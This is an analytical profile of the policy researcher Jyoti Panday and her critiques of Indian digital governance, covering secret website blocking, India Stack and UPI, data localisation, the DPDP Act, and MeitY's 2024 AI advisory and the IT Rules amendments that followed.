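# Jyoti Panday on India's digital and AI governance

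## Who Jyoti Panday is and what she works on

Jyoti Panday is a policy researcher who writes about how India governs the internet, personal data and, more recently, artificial intelligence. She is Regional Director for Asia at the Internet Governance Project (IGP), a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Her main claim is that the Indian government speaks of sovereignty, safety and responsibility while extending its own control over data, platforms and AI, and that favoured domestic companies often benefit. She has made this case chiefly in three texts: a 2023 study of India Stack, the country's linked digital systems for identity, payments and data sharing; a March 2024 analysis of a government notice on AI models; and *Analyzing India's AI Industrial Policy*, a 2024 chapter for the AI Now Institute written with Mila Samdub.

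Before that, she spent years on narrower questions, such as who may order a website to remove a page, whether users ever find out, and what protects people's data once it leaves the country. Much of her later argument already appears in this earlier work.

### The Indian setting

Most of the rules Panday writes about come from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). Its main instrument is the Information Technology Act, which Parliament passed in 2000 and has since amended. The Act covers "intermediaries", meaning services that store or transmit other people's content, such as social networks, search engines and internet providers. An intermediary that meets certain conditions has "safe harbour", which is protection from liability for what its users post. A company with millions of users cannot check every post, so it can hardly operate without this protection, and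 the government can change how the company behaves by rewriting the conditions, without banning anything. Section 69A of the Act gives the government a more direct power, to order intermediaries to block content.

Digital public infrastructure (DPI), a newer term, means shared digital systems for identity, payments and data exchange that the state promotes and that both public and private services use. India Stack is India's set of these systems.

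### Career

Panday has a master's degree in public policy from Queen Mary, University of London. In 2015 she was a programme officer at the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), a non-profit research organisation in Bengaluru, where she worked on internet governance and the role of intermediaries in protecting users' rights. Her CIS author page lists ten pieces from May 2015 to April 2016. Half are about institutions that run or discuss the internet: three on the US government's handover of its oversight of internet names and numbers, and two on the group that advises the UN's Internet Governance Forum.

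In 2016 APrIGF, the Asia Pacific regional forum on internet governance, introduced her as a former CIS officer now consulting for the telecom research centre at the Indian Institute of Management, Ahmedabad. By October 2017 she was Asia Policy Fellow at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group. But her biographies at the Internet Governance Project (IGP) and Tech Policy Press both list the Ahmedabad post immediately before IGP, so she seems either to have held it alongside the EFF fellowship or to have returned to it afterwards. She was at IGP by 2023.

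In 2024–25 she was also a fellow in the first year of the U.S.-India AI Fellowship Program, run by ORF America and the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. The programme takes ten people from each country, drawn from government, industry and universities. Her cohort included a programme director of MeitY's AI mission, so she was working fairly close to the officials she criticises.

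### The Manila Principles

The best-known project of Panday's CIS years is the *Manila Principles on Intermediary Liability* (2015), a set of standards for laws on when an intermediary must answer for, or remove, what its users post. A coalition that included EFF, CIS and the free-speech organisation Article 19 published them on 24 March 2015. Panday helped develop them, but the text has no individual authors, so particular clauses can't be attributed to her. Speaking for CIS in the launch statement, Article 19's *Philippines*, she explains the motive by saying that people ask for removals for good and bad reasons, and that "It's easy for important, lawful content to get caught in the crossfire."

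Under the Principles, an intermediary that has not modified a user's content should not be liable for it, and no law should make it monitor content in advance. The central rule is that the state may compel a removal only through an order from an independent and impartial court that has found the material unlawful. The order has to identify the content, set out the evidence and, where relevant, state how long the restriction lasts. If an order does not meet these requirements, the intermediary may ignore it without penalty.

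When a ministry or a private complainant sends a request without a court order, the company does not have to judge whether the content is legal. The law may require a hosting service only to forward the complaint to the user or explain why it cannot, which is known as "notice and notice". A company that faces liability for guessing wrong will remove whatever looks risky, so the Principles leave the decision to a judge.

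The remaining rules limit what a court or legislature may do with that power. A restriction should cover only the specific content at issue, and only where and while it is unlawful. The content's author should have a hearing beforehand, except in exceptional cases. The author should also have a right of appeal, with the content reinstated if the appeal succeeds. Governments must publish their rules, report on their orders, and refrain from informal pressure, including pressure on companies to adopt so-called voluntary practices. Wherever the service can display a notice, it should tell readers what is missing and why.

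Stanford CIS (2015), an American law school centre separate from Panday's employer, welcomed the document but called the court-order rule "an extreme position", since many countries were then moving towards removal by administrative bodies. It is also hard to picture judges keeping up with the volume of cases in a country like South Korea, which, as Panday later noted, censors about 10,000 web addresses a month. But the rule requires a judge only when the law compels a company to remove a post. Companies can still remove posts under their own published policies, which accounts for a lot of everyday moderation.

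### Secret blocking in India

Section 69A fails these standards at the first step, because the executive issues the orders and no court need be involved. Panday discussed the section in *The Internet Has a New Standard for Censorship*, a January 2016 article for the Indian news site The Wire. The Supreme Court had recently upheld the section in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*. The judges found it narrow and its safeguards adequate, and noted that anyone with a complaint about procedure could bring a writ petition.

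Panday answers that people cannot challenge an order they do not know about. The blocking rules make requests and orders confidential. They also call for notice to the "person or intermediary", so officials can comply by telling only the company, and a company that wants to avoid trouble with the government keeps quiet. The user sees an error message and often takes it for a technical fault. With no public list of blocked sites, anyone studying Indian censorship had to rely on leaks and press reports. Panday argues that readers are also entitled to know the legal ground for a block, because Indian courts have read the constitutional right to free speech as covering receiving information as well as giving it.

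She proposed a small technical remedy. When a browser requests a page, the server replies with a three-digit code, such as 404 for a page it cannot find or 403 for a request it refuses. In December 2015 the body that approves internet standards accepted a new code, 451, for pages withheld for legal reasons. The number refers to Ray Bradbury's novel about book burning. The engineer Tim Bray set out the final standard in *An HTTP Status Code to Report Legal Obstacles* (2016). Software can read the code, so if internet providers used it, researchers could count blocks automatically and distinguish censorship from technical faults. Panday thought it would also help hold providers to account when they had blocked an entire domain but the order named only a single page.

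But sending the code is voluntary. Panday says that no Indian law prevented providers from using it, which fits poorly with her account of a confidentiality rule that leads them to assume nobody else should hear of a block. Companies this cautious seem unlikely to volunteer. She also grants that a government could dictate which code to send, and says that observers should treat such an order as evidence of systematic rights violations.

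Her diagnosis has held up well. When a legal group filed an information request in August 2017, MeitY gave a total of 11,422 blocked websites but refused to name them, citing national security and public order, the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) later reported. All five internet providers in a CIS study that year also declined to share the information they had. Blocks rose from 471 in 2014 to 9,849 in 2020, according to Sehgal and Grover's *Online Censorship*. Officials still treat each order as a state secret and often withhold it even from the people whose posts it covers, according to Tech Policy Press' *Three Justifications and the AI Accelerant of India's Digital Censorship Infrastructure*.

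### Data sovereignty without privacy

In Panday's work, "safe harbour" also refers to an unrelated agreement that let American companies bring Europeans' personal data to the United States if they promised to follow certain privacy principles. According to the media law blog Inforrm (2020), the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems complained to the Irish data regulator in 2013 about Facebook's transfer of his data. The regulator rejected the complaint, and Schrems went to the Irish High Court, which referred the matter to the European Court of Justice. That court struck down the agreement in October 2015.

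Panday responded to the ruling within days in *Contestations of Data, ECJ Safe Harbor Ruling and Lessons for India*, a post for the Centre for Internet and Society. She thought the real issue was whether American surveillance for national security met the tests of necessity and proportionality, and whether Europeans had any remedy if it did not. She doubted that the reforms then before the US Congress would provide one, because they covered records shared for law enforcement but not intelligence gathering. She described the ruling as an assertion of "data sovereignty". She admitted that the term had no firm definition, and used it for the various ways states try to control data produced in or passing through their networks.

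Panday then turned to India, where the government was pressing companies to open data centres. An Indian delegate had told a UN telecommunications meeting the year before that respect for "sovereignty of information" would increase trust. Panday replied that without a recognised right to privacy, and some way for citizens to seek redress, "the demand of data sovereignty rings empty." Schrems could challenge a foreign government's surveillance and an American company because European law gave him a right and a court to enforce it. Indians had neither, and moving the servers to India would not provide them or stop companies from using the data for advertising. She wanted India to write a data protection law first, with a data controller and with tests of necessity and proportionality for the state's requests for access.

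She also made a weaker, economic argument, citing an industry survey that put the losses of Indian outsourcing firms at $2–2.5 billion because the European Union did not regard India as "data secure". The survey sampled 15 companies, and the industry that produced it stood to gain from India gaining that status. Panday also recognized that expensive privacy rules can entrench big companies by keeping smaller ones out.

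One of the gaps she identified closed in August 2017, when nine Supreme Court judges ruled unanimously that privacy is a fundamental right, as Human Rights Watch's *India's Supreme Court Upholds Right to Privacy* (2017) reported. European doubts about Indian data protection lasted longer. Jain's *A Curious Case of EDPS's Refusal* reports that the EU's data supervisor refused the European Investment Bank's request to send personal data to India, for lack of firm evidence that protection there was "essentially equivalent". The supervisor disclosed this in its annual report for 2024. The refusal covered several countries, including India, so it only modestly supports Panday's point, but it involves the same obstacle she wrote about in 2015.

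At EFF she turned to the regulation of "over-the-top" services, meaning messaging and video services that run over the internet and compete with phone companies and broadcasters. *Regulating OTTs a risky move* (Bushell-Embling, 2017) reports a post in which she noted that Indonesia, Thailand and India were all considering rules for them. EFF argued at the time that governments were often acting under pressure from established telecom companies that wanted protection from competition. These may not be Panday's own words, but the argument is close to what she later said about favoured Indian firms. She also wrote UNESCO's 2017 media freedom report for Asia and the Pacific.

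### IGP's position and hers

IGP began in 2004 and spent its first decade at Syracuse University. Georgia Tech's *Internet Governance Project Comes to the School of Public Policy* announced its move there in 2015. On its *About Us* page, IGP says it supports open trade in information services and a system of governance "rooted in nonstate actors", and opposes "censorship, nationalism and jurisdictional fragmentation of online services". Its model is the US government's handover of oversight of internet names and numbers to a body outside any government's control, which IGP campaigned for early and Panday wrote about at CIS. An Internet Governance Project review of 2023 called states' pursuit of digital sovereignty a "retrograde tendency", and named Europe and the United States alongside China. The group's funders have included the Ford Foundation, the US National Science Foundation and private-sector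 organisations.

Panday's writing before she joined IGP is more conditional. In 2015 she did not object to a European court asserting sovereignty over data, because the assertion rested on a right that an individual could enforce. She criticized India for wanting the same authority without providing such a right. Someone who holds IGP's general view would object to both claims of authority. A reader can therefore accept her criticism of India without accepting that states should never claim authority over data.

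Her author archive at the Internet Governance Project (IGP) mixes work on her own subjects with institutional statements and what look like group news digests. For example, it includes an announcement that IGP was leaving an international network against terrorist content, and several round-ups of American court cases and AI policy. Neither is good evidence of what Panday herself thinks. The India Stack study and the analysis of the AI notice are much better guides.

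## India Stack, data localisation and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act

Panday's *India Stack* (2023) is her fullest account of how the Indian state extends its control over data. She calls India Stack "a deliberate attempt to embed hand-picked national champions" in the basic workings of the digital economy.

India Stack has four layers. Aadhaar, a number tied to a person's fingerprints and iris scans, proves identity. DigiLocker stores official documents. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) moves money between bank accounts, and a consent layer lets people authorise one institution to pass their data to another. Developers connect their apps to these layers through APIs, published interfaces that let one program make requests of another.

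When it released the paper, the Internet Governance Project summarised Panday's explanation as three shifts. "State-market collaboration" means the government hands the design and running of public systems to bodies that work closely with private developers. "Scale" means businesses use the state's power to bring in enormous numbers of users, which helps promoters claim that the systems are digital public infrastructure (DPI). "Data sovereignty" is the state's motive. She thinks the state backs the project to extend its authority over data, and that correcting market failures is a minor reason at most.

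### From state planning to National Information Utilities

Panday traces the collaboration to the 1950s. India had little private capital after independence, so the government invested in critical industries, wrote rules that favoured chosen firms, and created demand by having public bodies use their products. These firms, some public and some private, were the first national champions. Later governments cut tariffs and let in foreign companies, and software exports grew from $734 million in 1995–96 to $4 billion in 1999–2000. Public bodies remained the main customers at home.

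Panday traces India Stack to the National Knowledge Commission, an advisory body that the government set up in 2005. One member was Nandan Nilekani, co-founder of the software company Infosys. A group he chaired recommended a central organisation to redesign public services, with a board drawn from government and the IT industry. In 2009 he became chairman, with the rank of a cabinet minister, of the new Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which issues Aadhaar numbers. He picked volunteers from the private sector to help build the system.

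Nilekani also headed a finance ministry group that proposed "National Information Utilities", companies with a public purpose and at least 51% private ownership that would plan and run complex government technology projects. The government would hold shares and a board seat, set the direction, and use its authority to get the service widely adopted. Once the system was running steadily, the government would become an ordinary paying customer, free to switch to another supplier. But the group admitted that, because of high start-up costs and network effects, the utilities were "essentially set up as natural monopolies", so the government would probably have no other supplier to choose.

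Panday says this model launched India Stack, but her own evidence suggests that UIDAI and the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs UPI, came before the model. The proposal refers to both repeatedly, and she concludes that they were its blueprint. They also don't fit the definition very well, since UIDAI began as a government office and public sector banks own most of NPCI.

Panday's claims about the people involved are better supported. While he ran UIDAI, Nilekani also chaired a task force on subsidy payments, where he advised the government to create demand for the system he was building. The task force recommended that banks accept Aadhaar as proof of identity and that people receive money through their Aadhaar number.

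### Restricting data and accumulating it

Panday argues that India's version of data sovereignty has two parts, which she calls restriction and accumulation. The state restricts data when it limits who may hold it or where they may send it. It enables accumulation when it helps or forces public bodies and domestic companies to collect and share data. In both cases, officials decide who gets to use the data. A government might do both at once, for example by keeping foreign firms away from a dataset while opening it to Indian start-ups.

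Data localisation is the main form of restriction. Rules from 2017 require insurers to keep policyholders' records in Indian data centres and bar broadcasters from sending subscriber data abroad unless the law permits it. In 2022 the government's cybersecurity agency told organisations to keep 180 days of computer logs within Indian jurisdiction. Officials usually justify such rules as protecting privacy or security, but Panday argues that storing months of logs makes people easier to watch.

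Panday's examples of accumulation include a 2019 draft e-commerce policy, which treated the country's data as a national asset that the government holds in trust, and a committee's proposal to make companies share anonymised data. These are weaker evidence than Aadhaar and UPI, which collect data simply because hundreds of millions of people use them. The government withdrew both the e-commerce draft and a 2022 plan to sell public datasets after opposition, and Panday grants that democracies commonly require some sharing of non-personal data.

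Supporters of localisation often say that foreign companies are colonising India's data. Mukesh Ambani, chairman of the conglomerate Reliance Industries, has called for keeping the nation's data within its borders. Panday rejects the comparison to colonialism because exchanging data is nothing like military occupation, and because the comparison distracts from surveillance by India's own government. She also sees a contradiction in the promise to "empower" people through their data. People who controlled their own data might choose to store it with a foreign cloud company, so a government that took empowerment seriously would have to accept less sovereignty.

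### Who builds, runs and profits from UPI

The payments layer is a good test of her argument because many private companies take part in it. Banks founded NPCI in 2008, partly to compete with the American card networks. To build UPI, NPCI worked with iSPIRT, an association of Indian software entrepreneurs who contributed as volunteers. The private company RS Software wrote the server code, and Juspay, also private, built a component used in every UPI app.

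A customer links a bank account to an app, scans a shop's QR code and enters a PIN, and the money goes directly from the customer's bank account to the shop's. Each purchase involves at least seven parties: the customer and the shop, a bank for each, an app for each, and NPCI in the middle. NPCI sets the technical standards and the terms for joining. The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, regulates NPCI, nominates one of its directors and approves its chairman and chief executive. In 2017 the Reserve Bank overruled NPCI's board to install its own choice of chief executive, and some directors filed notes of dissent.

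State policy also brought in users. In November 2016 the government cancelled the 500- and 1,000-rupee notes, and people short of cash turned to digital payments. Since January 2020 the law has barred banks from charging for payments through UPI or RuPay (NPCI's card network). Larger businesses have to accept both. UPI handled about 74 billion transactions in 2022. But Panday puts its share of the digital payments market at only about 3.3%, because older bank-transfer systems still carry most large payments.

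Hardly anyone profits from the payments themselves. The industry estimated the cost of free payments at 80 billion rupees, while government support in 2021 was 15 billion. Companies therefore try to make money from lending and advertising, using what they learn about people's spending. The firms best placed to do this are two foreign-owned ones, Google Pay and Walmart's PhonePe, which together handle about 81% of UPI payments. NPCI announced a 30% limit on any one company's share but postponed the deadline to December 2024.

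That fits poorly with a thesis about national champions. RuPay might be one, but its share of the debit card market had not grown for three years. Panday also notes that Reliance Jio, Bharti Airtel and the Adani Group are investing in data centres, though she does not show how much of this localisation caused. The best candidate for a national champion is NPCI, a non-profit company that banks own and the central bank steers. Her evidence therefore supports a claim about state control much better than a claim about favours to Indian business.

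State control is clearest in the localisation of payments data. In April 2018 the Reserve Bank gave companies six months to store all data on Indian payments only in India. It had NPCI add the requirement to its contracts, which extended the rule to app companies that the Reserve Bank did not license. WhatsApp was ready to launch payments in November 2019, but the Reserve Bank intervened over how it stored data. NPCI let it start a year later with at most 20 million users, and by April 2022 had raised the limit to 100 million, a fifth of WhatsApp's users in India. In 2021 the Reserve Bank began barring foreign card companies, including Mastercard and American Express, from taking new customers for not complying.

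The Reserve Bank said it needed local storage to supervise payments and keep data secure. Panday answers that the bank already had access to the data, and that whoever holds data controls access to it wherever the server is. She concedes that officials may find it easier to obtain data from an operator inside the country. She objects more strongly to how the authorities applied the rule. They never explained why WhatsApp faced a limit on users that other apps did not. The difference in treatment looks arbitrary, but it is poor evidence of protectionism, because the rivals that gained most from the delay were also American-owned.

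### The problems she identifies

Panday's most serious complaint is that people can't hold the builders of India Stack to account. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) does public work but is exempt from India's Right to Information Act. Volunteers did much of the design. Pramod Varma, the chief architect of Aadhaar, said in a video that they chose to be volunteers to avoid information requests and state audits. His statement is strong evidence for her point because he was one of the project's leaders.

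She also documents weak security. The state auditor found that UIDAI spent its first four years issuing numbers without verifying the documents people submitted. UIDAI had said private companies could not see unencrypted Aadhaar data, but an information request revealed that its biometric suppliers had "full access". A 2019 government audit of NPCI found unencrypted card numbers. Her figures on fraud are less alarming. The finance ministry counted just over 95,000 UPI frauds in 2022–23, or roughly one for every 780,000 payments at the 2022 volume, although Panday is probably right that many victims never report their losses.

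Another problem is that people were compelled to use Aadhaar. UIDAI presented it as voluntary and began issuing numbers in 2010, six years before Parliament gave it a legal basis. The Supreme Court repeatedly told the government not to deny people benefits for lack of a number, yet officials linked 22 more schemes to Aadhaar in the first three months of 2017. The court later struck down private companies' use of Aadhaar under contract, and a 2019 amendment restored much of their access. Panday accepts that Aadhaar has done some good, such as helping migrant workers collect rations outside their home state, but she objects that nobody limited its purpose.

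The consent layer is meant to give people more control over their data. Once a customer approves, a company called an account aggregator carries their financial records from, say, a bank to a lender. An electronic consent record states which data the lender may see, for what purpose and for how long. Panday doubts that this protects people much. They have to judge each request without knowing what will happen to their data, and many lack the time or digital skills. She wants limits on what companies may collect even when a customer has agreed.

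Her remedies include an independent payments regulator and an independent audit of India Stack's costs and benefits. She adds that its services would have worked better as purely market ventures, but the history she recounts suggests otherwise. Before UPI, digital payments ran on separate proprietary systems that did not work together, and banks resisted opening theirs to newer financial companies. This was a fairly ordinary market failure, and some public body probably had to help fix it.

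### The Digital Personal Data Protection Act

*India Stack* states that India has no data protection law, but this was out of date when the paper appeared, a couple of weeks after the Digital Personal Data Protection Act (DPDP Act) was published on 11 August 2023. In practice little had changed, because the Act would take effect only on dates the government chose.

Panday criticises the Act itself in only one paragraph, in her AI Now Institute chapter with Mila Samdub. They write that Parliament passed the final, "industry-friendly" version without public consultation, after civil society groups had spent years pointing out its problems. They criticise its weak requirements to notify people, narrow range of protected data, vague permission to process data without consent, and overbroad exemptions for companies and the state.

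They take much of this from other critics. They refer readers to an analysis of the bill by the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, for the list of faults, and the remark that this is really a data processing law comes from a Tech Policy Press interview. Panday had written about data protection before, including in a 2017 article in *Economic and Political Weekly*, and *India Stack* discusses earlier drafts of the law. But none of the main items in her archive at the Internet Governance Project is about the Act, so she is not a major source on it.

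The criticisms are mostly consistent with the Act's text, as *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of India, Explained* (Roy and Zanfir-Fortuna, 2023) describes it. Several rounds of consultation took place over the years, but the final bill passed both houses and received the president's assent in just over a week. The government can exempt state bodies on grounds such as security and public order, and it can also exempt classes of companies. Organisations may process data without consent for certain "legitimate uses", and state bodies that do so generally need not answer people's requests to see or erase their data.

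The criticism that the Act's notice requirements are weak is only partly fair. A company that relies on consent must tell people what data it wants, why it wants it, and how to complain, but this duty does not cover most processing without consent. Calling the Act "industry-friendly" is also only partly accurate. It exempts firms that do outsourced work on foreigners' data from most duties, but it gives companies fewer grounds for processing data without consent than European law does.

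The Act is looser on localisation than Panday's account suggests. A 2018 draft required companies to store some data in India, and a 2022 version allowed transfers only to approved countries. The final Act permits transfers anywhere unless the government restricts them, and leaves in place existing rules for industries such as banking. But it sets no criteria for new restrictions, so the government can still decide case by case when data may leave India, which is the kind of discretion Panday objects to.

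Most of the Act's protections were not in force in late 2026. The main duties and penalties begin on 13 May 2027, according to Rijo (2026) in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*. Verma (2026) explains in *DPDP Dilemma* that companies have been able to apply since 13 November 2026 to become "consent managers", through which people can give, review and withdraw consent. The idea comes from India Stack's consent layer. The system for sharing data is therefore being built before most of the duties to protect that data take effect, much as Panday would have predicted, though consent managers do need time to set up before companies can use them.

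Applications go to the Data Protection Board, which is also supposed to hear complaints and impose fines. The Board had no chairperson or members as of 14 November, Hindustan Times reported in *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026), although the ministry had invited applications for the posts in May. Courts were already referring people to the Board, according to Chaudhary's *India's Data Protection Board* (2026). In March the Supreme Court asked the government to respond to a petition against parts of the Act, including the state exemptions and the government's control over Board appointments, according to Digital Watch's *India AI governance faces court, privacy and cyber pressures*.

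### A model for other countries?

India promotes India Stack abroad as digital public infrastructure and has made agreements on UPI payments with countries including France, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Panday thinks India is partly motivated by fear of sanctions, because Western governments cut Russian banks off from the SWIFT payments network in 2022. She doubts other countries could match India's numbers without similarly permissive laws and politics.

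She debated this with supporters of DPI at a UN Internet Governance Forum workshop in December 2024, which Digital Watch recorded in *WS #257 Emerging Norms for Digital Public Infrastructure* (2024). The French ambassador Henri Verdier argued that India had built only a thin common layer and left the rest to the market, which produced some 600 payment services. He also put the cost of Aadhaar at about $1 per person, compared with $100 for most European digital identities. Two apps handle about four-fifths of payments, so the number of services is a poor measure of competition, but a small company can at least enter the market without building its own network.

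Luca Belli, a Brazilian law professor, made a stronger case. Before Brazil's central bank launched its own payment system, Pix, in 2020, Visa and Mastercard handled all digital payments there and charged 3–5%. Belli said a free public alternative broke their hold on the market, which no competition authority could have done. The central bank also made WhatsApp wait until Pix was running, because he thought everyone would otherwise have used WhatsApp. That is a decent argument for the sort of delay Panday criticises in India, but it depends on regulators giving public reasons, and Belli himself faulted NPCI for secrecy. NPCI can refuse information requests, whereas Brazil's central bank has to answer those about Pix.

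Panday asked whether countries were "replacing one monopoly with another kind of monopoly". She also questioned treating scale as proof of success. Officials tied Aadhaar to welfare, she said, because that was the quickest way to get people to adopt it, so high enrolment is weak evidence that people wanted it or that it works well for them. She said the state has much more say over Aadhaar, which grew out of national security concerns, than over UPI, which banks developed to compete with the card networks. Her paper tends to blur this distinction. On this account, the two systems came to share the label of sovereignty only later, which fits her evidence better than a single deliberate plan does.

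Her main proposal was to define DPI more narrowly. She complained that governments were relabelling ordinary software as infrastructure to attract money and attention, and asked whether the word "public" should require open standards or public funding. Anriette Esterhuysen, a South African internet governance specialist who saw DPI as a chance to fill gaps in public services, agreed that the definition should be narrower. If "public" meant that citizens could demand information from the operator, for example, Pix would qualify and UPI, as NPCI now runs it, would not.

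## The 2024 AI advisory and India's rules for platforms

In early 2024 a journalist asked Gemini, Google's AI chatbot, whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies were "fascist". Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then minister of state for IT, called Gemini's handling of the question "malicious" and said it broke the rules for intermediaries and the criminal law. On 1 March, a few weeks before a general election, MeitY issued an advisory on AI.

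Panday analysed it in *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory*, a post that the Internet Governance Project published on 12 March 2024. The ministry wanted platforms to:

- get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models to users in India;
- label those models as fallible;
- show a "consent popup" warning users that the output might be wrong;
- embed metadata in AI-generated content to make it traceable;
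- ensure that their systems did not permit bias or discrimination, or threaten the electoral process;
- warn users that dealing in unlawful content could cost them their accounts or land them in legal trouble;
- report within 15 days on what they had done.

The demand for permission caused the most alarm. Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, quotes the wording, which covers any "unreliable" model, software or algorithm for "users on the Indian Internet". All language models make mistakes, so a strict official could have required permission for every one of them. Panday reports industry warnings of a new "license-raj", a reference to the decades when Indian businesses needed government permits for much of what they did.

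Panday writes that the ministry "mandates" permission, but advisories are not binding rules under Indian law, according to *India's foray into regulating AI* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. As ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) later explained, no rule at the time made safe harbour depend on following advisories, and platforms could contest them or delay complying. Still, companies that rely on safe harbour have good reason to take the ministry's advisories seriously, because the ministry writes the conditions for that protection.

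### The duties in the IT Rules 2021

Those conditions are in the IT Rules 2021. Parliament gave intermediaries protection from liability in 2008, and the government first set out the conditions in 2011, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review*. The 2021 rules, which the minister at the time called "soft-touch", replaced that version. They gave platforms at most 36 hours to remove illegal content after a government or court order and required them to appoint officers to handle complaints from law enforcement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After spats with Rihanna and Twitter, India rolls out new rules* (2021). Messaging services must also be able to identify who first sent a message, which PRS thinks may harm people's privacy.

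Panday argues that the government has used these rules, despite their limitations, to control AI companies. Her examples don't fit that claim very well. One is the pressure on Netflix and Amazon Prime over material that officials consider "vulgar", but a complaint about a vulgar series has nothing to do with AI. Nor did the government need to stretch the 2021 rules to reach streaming services, because the rules cover online content providers as well as social media. Regulation of streaming and AI has since come to overlap more. An advisory to streaming services and news sites in November 2026 covered nine areas, including AI-generated content, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre asks OTT platforms, news sites to time-stamp visuals* (2026).

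Her other example is the duty of social networks to remove deepfakes promptly. The government told the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of Parliament, that the rules on prohibited information already covered misinformation and deepfakes, and that platforms would lose safe harbour if they failed to act. This reading is fairly modest, because a deepfake posted on a social network is still a user's post, whatever software produced it. The government stretched the rules much further when it applied them to the model itself.

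### Panday's objections

Panday points out that the IT Rules do not explicitly classify AI models as intermediaries or publishers. The law defines an intermediary by whether it handles a record on behalf of another person, according to PSA Legal's *India's New Intermediary Guidelines*. A social network that carries a user's post clearly qualifies. Gemini is harder to classify because it composes the answer itself. Safe harbour fits it even less well, since the law protects a service only if it does not initiate the transmission, choose the recipient or modify the content. Panday doubted that the government's interpretation would hold up and thought someone might challenge the advisory in court.

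She does not address the drawback of this argument for Google. If Google is not an intermediary for what Gemini writes, MeitY can't use the conditions of safe harbour to make it ask for permission, but Google also can't claim safe harbour when Gemini defames somebody. Chandrasekhar said the advisory would help shield AI companies from liability, and a company might sensibly accept some extra duties in return for that protection, if the law really offered it.

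Her doubt was well founded, because the government still had not settled the question more than two years later. In July 2026 it was asked in Parliament whether chatbots were intermediaries, and whether it would issue guidelines to separate systems that pass on other people's content from systems that generate their own. Jitin Prasada, by then the minister of state, replied that the answer depended on the nature of the service and its functions, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026).

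Panday also noticed that the advisory didn't match the minister's account of it. Chandrasekhar said the directions were mainly for "significant platforms" and that startups would not need permission, but the text made no distinction by size. A startup's lawyer would have had to rely on the text, since a minister's assurance can change quickly. The phrase "significant platforms" was also unclear. The IT Rules use "significant" for social networks with at least five million registered users in India, and a chatbot company whose customers never talk to one another may not be a social network.

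Panday would object to the exemption even if it were written into the text. She argues that a rule based on size alone does not address the harms of AI and could hinder competition. Her example is Krutrim, a model its makers presented as an Indian alternative to ChatGPT. It launched to considerable interest in early 2024, and users soon found that its answers were full of errors and invented facts. Panday thinks it was plainly not ready for wide use, yet it drew far less attention than Gemini.

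Here the post comes closest to her argument about favoured domestic firms, but the evidence is thin. She does not say whether she means attention from officials or from the press. Krutrim also got facts wrong, whereas Gemini offended the government, and an Indian model that gave Gemini's answer about Modi might have been in just as much trouble. The comparison is better evidence that officials cared more about political embarrassment than about reliability. Her point about competition is also doubtful, because an exemption for startups would normally help them against larger rivals.

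Panday's broadest objection is to the permission requirement itself, because it would let the government "strategically exert control" over which AI systems companies develop and release. The requirement would probably not have kept large companies out of India, since they can afford to test their models and apply for approval. Her concern still seems right as far as it goes. If officials can refuse permission without published criteria, a company has a reason to please them even if they never refuse anyone. The Reserve Bank had similar power over WhatsApp when it delayed the company's payments service, as Panday described in *India Stack*.

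### The ministry backs down

MeitY replaced the advisory on 15 March, three days after Panday's post. The new version dropped the permission requirement after "scathing criticism from startups and investors", according to *Beyond the AI Advisory* by CeRAI, a research centre for responsible AI. It kept most of the rest, including the requirement that platforms tell users a model's output might be unreliable. Services that could be used to make deepfakes still had to label them and embed metadata or an identifier to help trace their origin and creator, according to AI Spectrum India's *India's MeitY advisory on AI sparks industry debate*.

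Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, sees the episode as proof of the "nimbleness and agility" of the government's approach to AI. This is partly right, since the ministry heard the complaints and corrected its mistake in two weeks, which a parliament could hardly have done with a statute. But the ministry could reverse itself so quickly because it had issued the advisory with so little procedure. CeRAI was more sympathetic to the original advisory than Panday was, and called it "timely" because it tried to contain untested models, bias and deepfakes. Yet CeRAI drew nearly the opposite lesson from Nachiappan's, and called for more consultation and a longer-term approach.

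The withdrawal also meant that no court had to decide whether MeitY could require permission. Panday's view that judges might have objected was plausible. In September 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down as unconstitutional another part of the IT Rules, which provided for a government fact-checking unit, according to NeGD, the government's e-governance division.

The post is the newest in Panday's author archive at the Internet Governance Project and the only one there about India's rules for platforms. She has not written there about the replacement or the later changes, so readers can compare them with what she expected but can't assume how she would judge them.

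Her fear that the government would license AI models has not come true so far. The national AI governance guidelines of November 2025 took the opposite approach. Krishnan, the official presenting them, described a "conscious and deliberate approach of not leading with regulation", according to Tech Policy Press' *India's New AI Governance Plan Is Much Ado About Nothing*. The article noted that the guidelines gave the government something to show at the AI summit it was about to host in New Delhi, and argued that they would have been more useful alongside concrete policies for industry.

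The guidelines mainly set up institutions. The law firm JSA (2025) lists a group to coordinate policy across ministries, an expert committee to advise it, and an AI safety institute to test systems and draft standards. Existing regulators, such as the Reserve Bank, enforce the rules in their own industries. But the government left those regulators out of the coordinating body it formed in 2026, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. The body's tasks include sorting uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". For now the body coordinates policy, but if "defer" became binding on companies, it would bring back something like the permission requirement.

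The Internet Governance Project, Panday's employer, commented on an earlier draft of these plans in *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025). It supported a coordinating group in principle, provided the group's power was checked, and doubted that labels and watermarks would do enough to address AI's risks. The comments do not carry Panday's name.

### From advice to binding rules

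Panday wrote in 2024 that MeitY was considering amending the IT Rules to cover AI. MeitY did so almost two years later. The amendments of 10 February 2026, which took effect ten days later, turned much of the surviving advisory into law. Intermediaries must now label lawful AI-generated content and attach traceable metadata to it. They must also use automated tools or other technical measures to stop people from making or spreading unlawful AI-generated content, and they lose safe harbour if they don't comply.

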